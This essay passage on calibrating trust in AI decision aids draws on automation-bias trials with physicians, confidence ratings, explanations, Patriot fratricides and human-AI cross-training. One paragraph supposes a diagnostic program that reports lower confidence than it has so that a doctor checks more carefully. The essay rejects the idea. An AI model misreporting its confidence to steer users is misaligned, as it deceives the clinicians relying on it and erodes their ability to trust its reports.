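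Suppose a doctor has watched a diagnostic program diagnose 200 patients correctly. She still can't infer much about how it will perform on a patient unlike any of them. Suppose she also knows that the program can check for a difference in blood pressure between the two arms, which can be a sign of a torn aorta, only when the nurse has entered both readings. She can then predict when it is likely to miss that condition. If she knows that its designers mainly wanted to catch heart attacks quickly, she will be less reassured when it doesn't flag other conditions.

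Trust that rests on several kinds of information tends to be more stable than trust that rests on one. A doctor who knows only a program's record can't tell whether an error was a fluke or a sign of a general weakness. In a study cited by Lee and See, factory and office workers adapting to computers based their trust first on trial and error, then on understanding the technology, and finally on faith. Faith saves effort, but people who rely on it may stop looking for signs that the machine has changed.

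Process is the hardest of the three to learn about with present AI. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) note in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* that a person gains little from watching a machine-learning system operate, and that watching adds to their workload. A language model can describe its reasoning in plain words, but the description may not match how it reached the answer. The doctor could then base her trust on a process the program never used.

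### A system that is less reliable in fog

Lee and See describe two properties of well-matched trust besides calibration. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes. *Specificity* is whether trust reflects the capability of a particular function, and the machine's capability at a particular moment, rather than its overall capability over a long period.

An invented example shows why calibration alone isn't enough. A rescue helicopter has a camera system that judges whether a landing site is free of wires and other obstacles. The system is right 95 per cent of the time in clear conditions, which make up 80 per cent of cases, and 60 per cent of the time in fog. The pilot alone is right 80 per cent of the time in both.

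| What the pilot does | Right in clear conditions | Right in fog | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the system | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Always follows the system | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Follows it in 80% of cases, chosen at random | 92% | 64% | 86% |
| Follows it in clear conditions only | 95% | 80% | 92% |

A pilot who believes that the system is right 88 per cent of the time has perfectly calibrated trust on average. Since 88 per cent is higher than her own 80, she always follows the system, and she makes two thirds of her mistakes in the fifth of cases with fog. To reach 92 per cent, she needs to trust the system less than herself in fog. If her trust drops only from 95 to 85 per cent, she keeps following the system and loses the whole gain because of poor resolution. If her trust falls to 60 per cent but only after several foggy flights, it has good resolution but poor specificity.

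The pilot also has to recognise the fog. Let *d* be the share of foggy cases in which she recognises it and uses her own judgement, and *f* the share of clear cases in which she does so by mistake. Her overall accuracy is then:

accuracy = 0.88 + 0.04*d* − 0.12*f*

Using her own judgement instead of the system's raises her accuracy by 20 percentage points in fog, which is a fifth of cases, and lowers it by 15 points in clear conditions, which are the other four fifths. If she recognises 90 per cent of the fog and wrongly distrusts the system in 10 per cent of clear cases, she is right about 90 per cent of the time. If she wrongly distrusts it in more than a third of clear cases, she would do better to follow it always, even if she recognised every case of fog. General warnings to be sceptical of AI can therefore make decisions worse, because they increase distrust in clear conditions as well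 as in fog.

A rare disease or a loose electrode might make a diagnostic program unreliable, and unlike with fog, the doctor may see nothing unusual. Most remedies that researchers have tested are meant to make such conditions easier to see or to give people more reason to look for them.

### Why measures of trust disagree

Researchers measure trust by giving people questionnaires, tracking how often they accept or override a machine's advice, and planting errors to see who notices them. These methods often give conflicting results because they measure different links in Lee and See's chain.

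Trust questionnaires measure attitudes, and often mix two of them. Matthews and colleagues distinguish *performance-based trust*, which is about whether the machine is competent, from *relation-based trust*, which is about whether it seems sincere and well-meaning. Most questionnaires used with robots don't separate the two, so a friendly program could get a high trust score from a doctor who doubts its diagnoses.

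Acceptance rates measure behaviour, which depends on workload, self-confidence and hospital rules as well as trust. They can't show whether people rely on the machine in the right cases. In the table above, one pilot follows the system at random and another follows it only in clear conditions. Both have an acceptance rate of 80 per cent, but their accuracy differs by almost 6 percentage points.

Experiments that plant errors in a machine's advice provide the most direct evidence of over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists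 rated correctly fell from about 80 per cent to 20, and the share for very experienced radiologists fell from 82 per cent to 46.

The method has its own bias. A system that gave wrong advice 30 per cent of the time would probably not stay in use, and readers who meet many errors may become suspicious when busy radiologists would not. Researchers who plant only errors also can't detect under-reliance, because a person who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

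Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored as prone to complacency about automation on a questionnaire detected 53 per cent of the automation's failures, while the others detected 19 per cent. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, as some research on trust between people also indicates. Selecting safety monitors because they say they distrust machines would therefore be a mistake. Some recent experiments record both attitude and behaviour. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, measured how much participants trusted the AI and how often they chose to use its predictions.

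### How trust changes with experience

People begin to trust or distrust a machine before they use it. Lee and See trace initial trust to experience with similar machines, reputation, gossip and a person's general willingness to trust. This willingness matters most when people have little else to go on, and less as the relationship develops. Occupation matters too. In one study, pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students who were less used to it.

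When people see a machine as a tool, a visible error can sharply lower their trust in it. Matthews and colleagues connect this with the *perfect automation schema*, the expectation that a tool will work almost without error if people use it properly. Someone with this expectation learns a lot from a single failure. By this account, people also judge a machine they see as a humanlike partner on its apparent intentions, so their trust doesn't depend on its competence alone.

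Some of the loss of trust after early errors is reasonable. Suppose the doctor judges the program only by its record. If it is right about four patients and wrong about the fifth, its record falls from 100 to 80 per cent, and it needs 15 correct answers in a row to reach 95 per cent. If the first error comes with the hundredth patient, the record falls only to 99 per cent. Even someone who weighed all the evidence equally would therefore react strongly to an early failure and recover slowly. An early record is also short, so the radiologists who saw ten correct suggestions in a row had weak evidence that the next forty would be as good.

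Errors lower a user's trust only if the user finds out about them. If a doctor never hears that a diagnostic program missed a torn aorta, she counts the case as a success. Her trust can then keep rising while the program's reliability stays the same. An obvious but harmless fault, such as a misspelt drug name, may lower her trust more than a missed diagnosis she never hears about.

Designers have borrowed apologies, promises to do better and explanations from human relationships as ways to repair trust in machines. Whether trust should be repaired depends on what has changed since the error. After the camera system apologises for misjudging a site in fog, it will still be right only 60 per cent of the time in fog, so a successful apology would restore the trust that led to the error. An explanation that fog had hidden the wires could be more useful, because the pilot could distrust the system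 in fog and keep using it in clear weather. If engineers have fixed the fault, test results from foggy flights would give her a better reason to trust it again.

Matthews and colleagues suggest that the right way to repair trust depends on which kind of trust has been damaged. A doctor who thinks the program is incompetent needs evidence of its competence, while one who thinks it ignores her may need a sign that it has taken her concerns into account. They cite a simulated mission in which US Air Force fighter pilots collaborated better with an automated teammate when its messages were benevolent. The result is promising, but better collaboration helps the crew only to the extent that the teammate is right.

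### Physicians who received wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors in the advice of a language model, GPT-4o. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult the model's recommendations and ordinary medical resources if they wished. Half the physicians got the model's own recommendations, while the rest got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

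Three physicians graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from. Participating physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 8 to 20). The participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice. About 70 per cent of the participants consulted the model, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

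The average understates the effect of an error because half the cases in the flawed group contained no errors. If the two groups did equally well on those three cases, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points.

Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors caused automation bias, but their trial can't fully rule out another explanation because it had no group working without AI. If physicians working alone would have scored about 73 per cent, the group with flawed advice missed the benefit of good advice but did no worse than it would have without the model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did measure accuracy without advice, and wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below that level. Together with the mammogram experiment, this makes it likely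 that at least some of the physicians in Pakistan were misled.

The trial was small, with 44 physicians, and because all of them had the same training, it can't show how much the training helped. Physicians were still prone to error after 20 hours of training, which included instruction in judging AI output. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, but the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the result depends less on the model's quality than on how physicians respond to plausible mistakes. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but physicians might then check it less often and be less prepared for the mistakes that remain.

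### Stated confidence

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into two kinds. Some encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves, and others help them understand how reliable the machine is. A stated confidence level is a remedy of the second kind. In the helicopter, a display that read "95 per cent" in clear conditions and "60 per cent" in fog would give the pilot the information she needs to reach 92 per cent accuracy.

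In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who also ran the wrong-advice trial, tested a version of this remedy with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases, three with deliberately wrong recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating for each recommendation and a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families.

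Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This is about half the gap that flawed advice produced in the earlier trial, although the trials used different models and physicians. These physicians also saw the benchmark figure, so the result can't show which one helped. The fog example suggests it was probably the ratings, because the benchmark figure is the same for every patient and can't improve resolution.

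The traffic light may work less well in a hospital than it did in the study, where the researchers inserted the errors by hand and three other models had a good chance of recognising them. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, other models trained on similar text may make the same one. They would then rate the wrong answer highly, and the doctor would see a green light beside it. A doctor who learns that green is usually right may also start relying on the light and stop reading the recommendation itself.

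### Explanations and fluent language

A program can explain why it suggests a diagnosis so that the doctor can judge whether the reason is good. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defences against manipulation by chatbots, summarises five earlier experiments with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer with their help took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. For example, if the program suggests a torn aorta and points to a difference in blood pressure between the arms, a nurse can repeat the measurement in a minute, whereas a well-written paragraph about the typical course of the condition gives the doctor nothing to check.

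In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) compared kinds of AI explanation in experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Participants in the study, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, saw images of skin conditions with an AI's prediction. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, one version showed only the prediction and a confidence level, and the others added similar images, a heat map of the important regions or a plain-language explanation from a language model.

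The plain-language explanations had the largest effects on lay people, whose accuracy rose by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and fell by about 21 per cent when it was wrong, according to the lead author in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The explanations made people follow the AI more without helping them tell good advice from bad. If the two figures are percentage points from the same starting level, lay people gain on average only when the AI is right more than about 62 per cent of the time.

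The physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied bad advice. However, lay people only had to decide whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians had to name the possible skin diseases, so comparing the two groups isn't a clean test of expertise. The medical students are better evidence because they had the same task as the physicians, and they were noticeably more likely to defer to wrong advice. Xu interprets this to mean that experts check an explanation against what they already know, whereas beginners treat it as part of the evidence.

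Explanations can also help experts when they use the experts' own terms. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed possible melanomas, first with an AI's predictions alone and then with added explanations that resembled a dermatologist's. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to detecting melanomas and to clearing harmless moles, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent. The gain was modest and uneven, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that the explanations significantly increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses. More confidence would not help the 20 whose accuracy fell in the later study.

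*AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on decision support, calls the general problem a "fluency trap", in which trust rises but decisions don't improve. Fluent language is a poor guide to reliability because a language model writes its wrong answers as smoothly as its right ones. A hesitant colleague gives some warning that she is unsure, but a program's prose can hide the difference between situations where it is reliable and situations where it isn't. This lowers the resolution of the reader's trust, meaning how closely it follows changes in reliability, even if that trust stays about right on average.

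Visible reasoning may add to the effect. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that step-by-step reasoning can make a model seem more humanlike and more knowledgeable than its reader, and so encourage *cognitive deference* (giving a machine's recommendation more weight than one's own assessment). The paper adds that deference is appropriate when the recommendation is good and the person has grounds for accepting it. For example, someone who knows little about cardiology should probably defer to a well-tested program. Deference is harmful when a person's only ground for it is that the machine appears to reason.

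### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing* is a remedy of the other kind. It interrupts people's automatic acceptance of advice, for example by making them commit to an answer before they see the machine's. The best-known test, by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, predates today's language models. *AI Watchdog* cites it as showing that forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did when each decision was independent of the others.

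Later results are less consistent. In a study of 373 people who judged the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent, three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. They were particularly ineffective for participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the people who most need help. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles that people give language models in decisions, reports that forcing can make automation bias worse in some settings.

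Xu and colleagues found that both physicians and lay people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first, especially when it included a plain-language explanation. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did slightly better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. Both results make sense if the order mainly changes how much people defer. Everett's AI was at least as accurate as the doctors, so deferring to it usually helped. The same order would do harm with a weaker program, or with a strong one in conditions where it is unreliable.

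A hospital could have doctors answer before they see the program's answer in cases where the program does worse than they do. An independent answer is worth having in these cases, and if the two answers differ, the doctors know that at least one is wrong. In routine cases where the program does better, requiring doctors to answer first may slow them down and make them less accurate. Similarly, the pilot could follow the system in clear conditions and commit to her own judgement first in fog. This approach requires someone to know in advance which cases the machine handles better.

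A machine could also warn people when they start to trust it too much or too little. The helicopter's software could record how often the pilot accepts its advice in each kind of weather. If it is right 60 per cent of the time in fog and she has accepted its last 20 judgements there, it could display both figures before the next landing. The warning would depend only on how reliable the software is in fog, not on whether its present answer is right. The software would still have to detect the fog, and a program that could detect all the conditions in which it is unreliable could simply display low confidence in them. The warning would therefore be most useful when the pilot has got used to ignoring the confidence figure, though she could get used to ignoring the warning too. *Who Does What?* mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians as one way such interruptions backfire.

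### Reliance under time pressure

Time pressure could increase or decrease reliance on a machine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to confirm independently. Having less time makes every check harder, so this predicts more reliance in an emergency. But a doctor may not have time to open the program. Matthews and colleagues add that operators of conventional automation commonly deal with a conflict by neglecting the machine and relying on their own judgement.

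How much a person relies on a machine probably depends on what the machine does when the person does nothing. If a program displays its diagnosis on a screen in front of a doctor, she can read it in less time than it takes to examine the patient again. If she has to type a question first, she will probably decide without the program. If the program acts unless she vetoes it, she relies on it by default.

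Stress could also reduce resolution without changing average trust, because it narrows the attention needed to notice that conditions have changed. Suppose the helicopter pilot normally recognises all the fog but notices only half of it while a casualty's condition is getting worse. Her overall accuracy falls from 92 to 90 per cent, entirely because her accuracy in fog falls from 80 to 70 per cent, but a questionnaire would show no change in how much she trusts the system.

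The trials of wrong advice don't test these predictions. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial, notes that mounting demands on physicians' thinking may gradually affect the quality of their decisions. But all the physicians in the trial had the same 75 minutes, or about 12 minutes a case, so the trial can't show what a shorter limit would do. Researchers could test this by giving the same flawed advice to physicians who have 12 minutes, three minutes or one minute per case, and recording what they accept and which checks they drop.

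Some remedies would do better than others in such a test because they take less time. A red light takes a moment to see, while an explanation has to be read, and answering first means taking the time to form an answer. A remedy that works in a twelve-minute case may therefore be useless in a one-minute case, even if people still believe in it.

### When neither can show the other wrong

Good resolution reduces mistaken disagreements but doesn't end them. The emergency doctor and her program may both have good reasons for their different diagnoses.

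To analyse a technical disagreement, the kind they expect people to have with a tool, Matthews and colleagues use the *lens model*, in which a judgement is a weighted sum of cues:

judgement = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is a cue, such as chest pain that spreads to the back, and each *w* is the weight that a person or machine gives it. Comparing the weights shows where the two judgements differ. The program may have given a lot of weight to a blood pressure reading that the doctor hasn't seen, or that she knows came from a badly fitted cuff. Either discovery could end the disagreement in seconds. If the doctor and the program have the same cues but weigh them differently, only past cases can show whose weights are better, and there is no time to consult them.

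In an experiment for the US Air Force, Matthews and colleagues asked people to judge whether a human figure was a security threat. After learning how strongly each cue indicated a threat, participants saw some cues themselves and received others from a human or AI partner with sensors. They combined the cues fairly rationally, but gave some, including signs of aggression, less weight when the partner reported them than when they were visible. People may therefore discount a machine's evidence most when they can't see the thing for themselves, which is when the evidence is most valuable.

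Someone who sees the machine as a humanlike teammate may experience a disagreement with it as a clash between two interpretations of the situation, or as a challenge to her role. Matthews and colleagues recommend dialogue that brings out each side's reasons and intentions, but they acknowledge that people who trust a teammate too much may accept its view without any dialogue. Dialogue also takes time, so it suits an intelligence analyst who has an afternoon better than a doctor who has two minutes.

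When time runs out, the partners don't have to settle who is right. The doctor can compare the harm that each possible error would do. Let *q* be the probability that the patient has a torn aorta when the program warns of one and the doctor disagrees. In invented figures, suppose that giving the clot-dissolving drug to a patient with a torn aorta adds 70 percentage points to the risk of death, and that delaying treatment for a heart attack adds 2. Scanning first is safer if:

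70*q* > 2(1 − *q*)

This is true whenever *q* is more than about 3 per cent. Suppose that among 1,000 patients who appear to have had heart attacks, five have torn aortas. The program warns about four of the five, and also about 50 of the others, so only 4 of its 54 warnings, or about 7 per cent, are right. If the doctor would otherwise give the drug to all 54 patients, scanning them first would cause about one death through delay and prevent almost three. She should therefore rely on every warning, even though calibrated trust means giving each one only about a 7 per cent chance of being right.

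A hospital can do this arithmetic beforehand and turn it into a rule, such as measuring blood pressure again in both arms and scanning unless the result makes a tear very unlikely. The doctor then wouldn't have to weigh the program's warning against their own judgment while the patient waits. The hospital would need to review the rule regularly, because more false warnings or a slower scanner would change the answer.

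When a person and a machine disagree and neither option is safer, it can matter more that everyone follows the same rule than which rule it is. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. One crew's collision-avoidance system told them to climb, while the air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller, but the other crew followed their own system and also descended. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board both. International rules now require pilots to follow the system if its instruction conflicts with the controller's. The rule works because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions, so that one climbs when the other descends. It would be much harder to justify for a diagnostic program that has no second system to coordinate with.

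### Remedies for tools and for teammates

People who see the machine as a tool and people who see it as a teammate both want it to show when it is outside the conditions in which it works well, to point to evidence that people can check quickly, and to keep a record that reveals errors nobody noticed at the time. Both groups can also accept rules, set in advance, for settling urgent disagreements.

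The two views differ over who should correct misplaced trust. Under the tool view, the machine displays its confidence and evidence in the same way every time, and the person adjusts her reliance on it. Shneiderman's control panels and logs serve this purpose. Under the teammate view, the machine also has to detect how the person is responding. Samu and colleagues conclude that an active teammate needs to adapt to the context, share an understanding of the task and negotiate authority with people as the situation changes. Such a program might repeat a warning that a doctor had dismissed too quickly, and add the reading she had missed. Crew resource management similarly teaches junior officers to repeat warnings that were dismissed.

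A program that responds to the doctor's trust could also start to influence it by misstating its confidence. If it detects that she accepts too much of its advice, it might show 70 per cent confidence when its real figure is 90, so that she checks more carefully. This may work for a while, but once she finds out, she can no longer tell whether a low number reflects a doubtful diagnosis or an attempt to make her check more carefully. A machine teammate would do better to show its real confidence and ask her to check more.

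## Training people and machines to work together

A confidence display helps only people who look at it, and someone who has never seen a machine fail has little reason to look. Instructors can give trainees a reason by letting them experience machine failures before they start work.

### Practising with a machine that fails

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested this with 23 engineering students who ran a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and listed the repair steps. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and other readings, each of which stayed on screen for ten seconds.

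The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to check it. For about half of the students, the aid worked perfectly during training. For the others, it missed two of the ten faults in training, and the researchers made sure the students noticed. Everyone then ran the system for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

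| Result | Students who were only warned | Students who met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

The training made students much better at noticing a fault when the alarm stayed silent, but it did nothing to stop them accepting a wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, with the same kind of simulation, students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, although they still didn't check everything. But they were no more watchful when the aid reported nothing. People apparently learn to distrust the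 function that failed, not the whole machine. An emergency doctor who had practised with false warnings of a torn aorta might therefore still miss a tear that her diagnostic program failed to report. Her training would need to include both false warnings and missed tears.

More checking isn't always enough. About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to refute it. They needed practice in interpreting the readings as well as checking them.

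The third row of the table shows how quickly people learn from a failure. One missed alarm during the test brought the students who had only been warned almost level with the others. Training lets people experience that first miss where nobody gets hurt. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, similarly found that an aid's failures affect people more strongly than good experience with it. This makes short drills effective, but it could also make trainees too suspicious of the aid. An aid that misses two faults in ten during a drill may miss one in a thousand at work, so instructors should tell trainees the real rate and explain why the drill has so many failures.

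The students took the test on the same day as the training, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last through months of work with an aid that never failed. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, that experts are as prone to automation bias as beginners, and that training can't prevent this bias. But the experiments suggest that training can make particular errors less common if trainees have met the same kind of failure before.

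### What the Patriot crews had rehearsed

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews using the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Patriot's radar and computers detect an object, classify it and guide a missile to it. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

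In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley explains what went wrong. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the shootings. He traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and the computer is more likely to misidentify what it detects.

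The system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew fired in self-defence. Commanders then wanted a second look at targets before the system fired, so they left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Ten days after the first shooting, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to the F-18.

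The officer either didn't know that his order would have this effect or forgot it under pressure. The new arrangement had turned a routine order into an order to fire, and the crews had had at most ten days of war to get used to it.

Hawley blames both the crews' trust in Patriot and their lack of skill. The trust came from the Army's satisfaction with Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War, which led to a policy that crews should trust the system without question. The lack of skill came from training, which the Army shortened after 1991 while also putting less experienced people in the crews. Instructors concentrated on getting crews certified for duty and judged them by how well they carried out what the Army's own inquiry called "rote drills". Hawley compares the result to the software, which also coped badly with anything unusual. The airline pilots who had only practised failures they knew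 were coming had the same weakness. In Hawley's account, the drills gave crews no way to find out when their trust was misplaced, and he calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

The laboratory's team recommended that the Army aim for expertise, which Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes as the ability to think critically about a developing situation. Crews would need mentoring from experts, suitable job experience and a lot of time. Hawley reports that the Army added cases like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 it had not made the training much longer, and soldiers still left the job before they became highly skilled. Crews testing new versions of the software still made similar mistakes, especially when events departed from the script.

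Two shootings are too few to show how much each cause contributed, and Hawley was defending warnings he had given the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper. That paper does show that he didn't come up with his explanation after the shootings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers some outside support. It compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, the combat system on the *Vincennes*, and treats training, procedures and policy as the factors that influence automation bias.

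Training may not fix some of the difficulty. The general who asked for the laboratory's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very poor at staying alert for a rare failure, and that expecting them to do it reliably is largely unreasonable. Simulators help less than they might because instructors struggle to reproduce the extreme situations in which a person most needs to step in.

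### Swapping roles

A crew can also learn about a partner by doing the partner's job. Team researchers call this *cross-training*. It can also mean hearing about a colleague's role or watching the colleague work, but changing places is most strongly linked to better teamwork. A nurse who has spent an hour running a simulated resuscitation has a better idea of which readings the doctor needs and when an interruption is unwelcome.

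Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, adapted cross-training for a person who places screws in three positions and an industrial robot that drills them. Some people place all the screws before any drilling, while others want each screw drilled as soon as it is placed.

The robot stores what it knows about the job in two sets of numbers. *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that the workbench will change from state *s* to state *s*′ when the robot takes action *a*. Since the person's choice is the only uncertain part, *T* describes what the robot expects the person to do. *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and it determines what the robot does itself. Training alternates between two phases:

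1. The partners work in their normal roles. The robot counts what the person does in each state and updates *T*.
2. They change places, so the person drills. Each time the person takes action *a* in state *s*, the robot adds a fixed amount to *R*(*s*, *a*), which makes it more likely to drill that way later.

The robot then works out the best plan for its new estimates, and the cycle starts again. How fast it learns depends on how much weight the designer gives the starting estimates. Suppose these count as ten earlier observations, and the person waited for the drill in eight of them. After seeing the person place the next screw without waiting six times, the robot would estimate the chance of waiting at 8 in 16.

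Thirty-six people trained with a simulated robot whose initial plan clearly differed from the one they preferred. One group cross-trained with the robot. The other group kept their own role and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad, which is a standard way to teach such a system. Everyone then did the job with a real robot.

After cross-training, 96 per cent of the drilling actions people wanted matched the robot's plan, compared with 75 per cent after rating. People who had cross-trained also trusted the robot more (3.8 against 2.8 on a five-point scale). Among the 20 people who liked to place one screw while the robot drilled another, those who had cross-trained worked at the same time as the robot for 5.4 seconds, compared with 3.2 for the others. They waited 7.2 seconds for it, compared with 10.2. Nikolaidis and Shah call this a 41 per cent reduction, but it is 29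 per cent, because the 41 per cent measures how much longer the other group waited.

The experiment shows that the robot learned more from a person's demonstrations than from ratings. It is weaker evidence that people learned from taking the robot's place, because a robot that had only watched them drill might have done as well. The participants also didn't have to hurry or deal with a failure. In interviews about training with AI teammates, 22 competitive gamers also preferred cross-training, but their preference doesn't show that it would improve their teams.

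A doctor could take her diagnostic program's place for an afternoon, having to diagnose each patient from only the electrocardiogram, the blood pressure and the nurse's notes. She would soon notice how much she normally learns from a patient's colour and way of speaking, and which mistakes anyone would make without that information. This part of cross-training doesn't require changing the program, so even a hospital that regards the program as a tool could do it.

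### Why a machine that practises with itself can fail with people

Developers often train an agent by *self-play*, in which it plays a game many times with copies of itself and repeats whatever earns a high score. This works well in two-player contests such as chess, because a strategy that does well against the best possible opponent does at least as well against a weaker one. A person's mistakes therefore only help the agent.

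An agent trained to cooperate with copies of itself may still fail with people. Suppose two partners meet in a narrow corridor and score 1 if they both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they block each other. In self-play, the copies may settle on keeping left and score 1 every time. With a person who keeps left with probability *h*, the agent's average score is *h*, which falls to 0 if the person always keeps right. Keeping right would have scored just as well in self-play, so the agent couldn't have learned there which side people use.

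*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) tested how well AI agents work with people in a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. They have to share the work and keep out of each other's way. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with people, who didn't take the efficient routes the agents had adapted to in training.

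The researchers then recorded pairs of people playing, trained a model to imitate them, and trained a new agent with this model as its partner. In a test with 60 people in five kitchens, teams with the new agent scored higher on average than teams with the self-play agents. The model was only a rough imitation, but it exposed the agent to partners who hesitate and take the long way round. The method depends on recordings of people doing the job, which are scarce for rare emergencies.

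*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse and colleagues, 2021) replaced recordings of human play with a variety of artificial partners. The researchers ran self-play many times from different random starting points, so that the agents developed different habits. They also kept copies from the beginning and middle of each run, which played like beginners and average players. They then trained a final agent with all of these partners. People scored more with this agent than with the others in the study, including one trained with an imitation of human play, and they preferred it as a partner.

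A high score doesn't guarantee that people will want to work with an agent. Siu and colleagues (2021) studied this in the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. Good players rely on shared conventions, so they often read more into a hint than its literal meaning. Each of the 29 participants played with two agents, one that followed rules written by people and one trained by a method meant to help it cooperate with strangers. The scores didn't differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based agent and found it easier to understand. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference in scores. Still, a crew that can't follow what its machine partner is doing may stop using it, and developers who look only at the score would miss this risk.

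In *OvercookedV2* (2025), Gessler and colleagues revised the explanation of the Overcooked results. They argue that self-play agents failed with new partners mostly because they ended up in situations they had never practised, not because the partners had different conventions. When they added such situations to the training, agents trained separately could cooperate. They concluded that the original game was a poor test of coordination and built a harder game in which the partners have different information.

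Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents with a single partner and varied the kitchen instead. Their software can generate billions of coordination problems. The resulting agents worked better with real people than competing agents, including in kitchens they had not seen. As with the pilots who practised varied failures, variety made it harder to succeed by memorising a routine.

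These experiments used small games in which a collision wastes a few seconds. They support testing an agent with people it hasn't worked with before, since its results with familiar partners can be badly misleading. They don't show that varied training would be enough for a machine in an operating theatre.

### Crews and uncrewed combat aircraft

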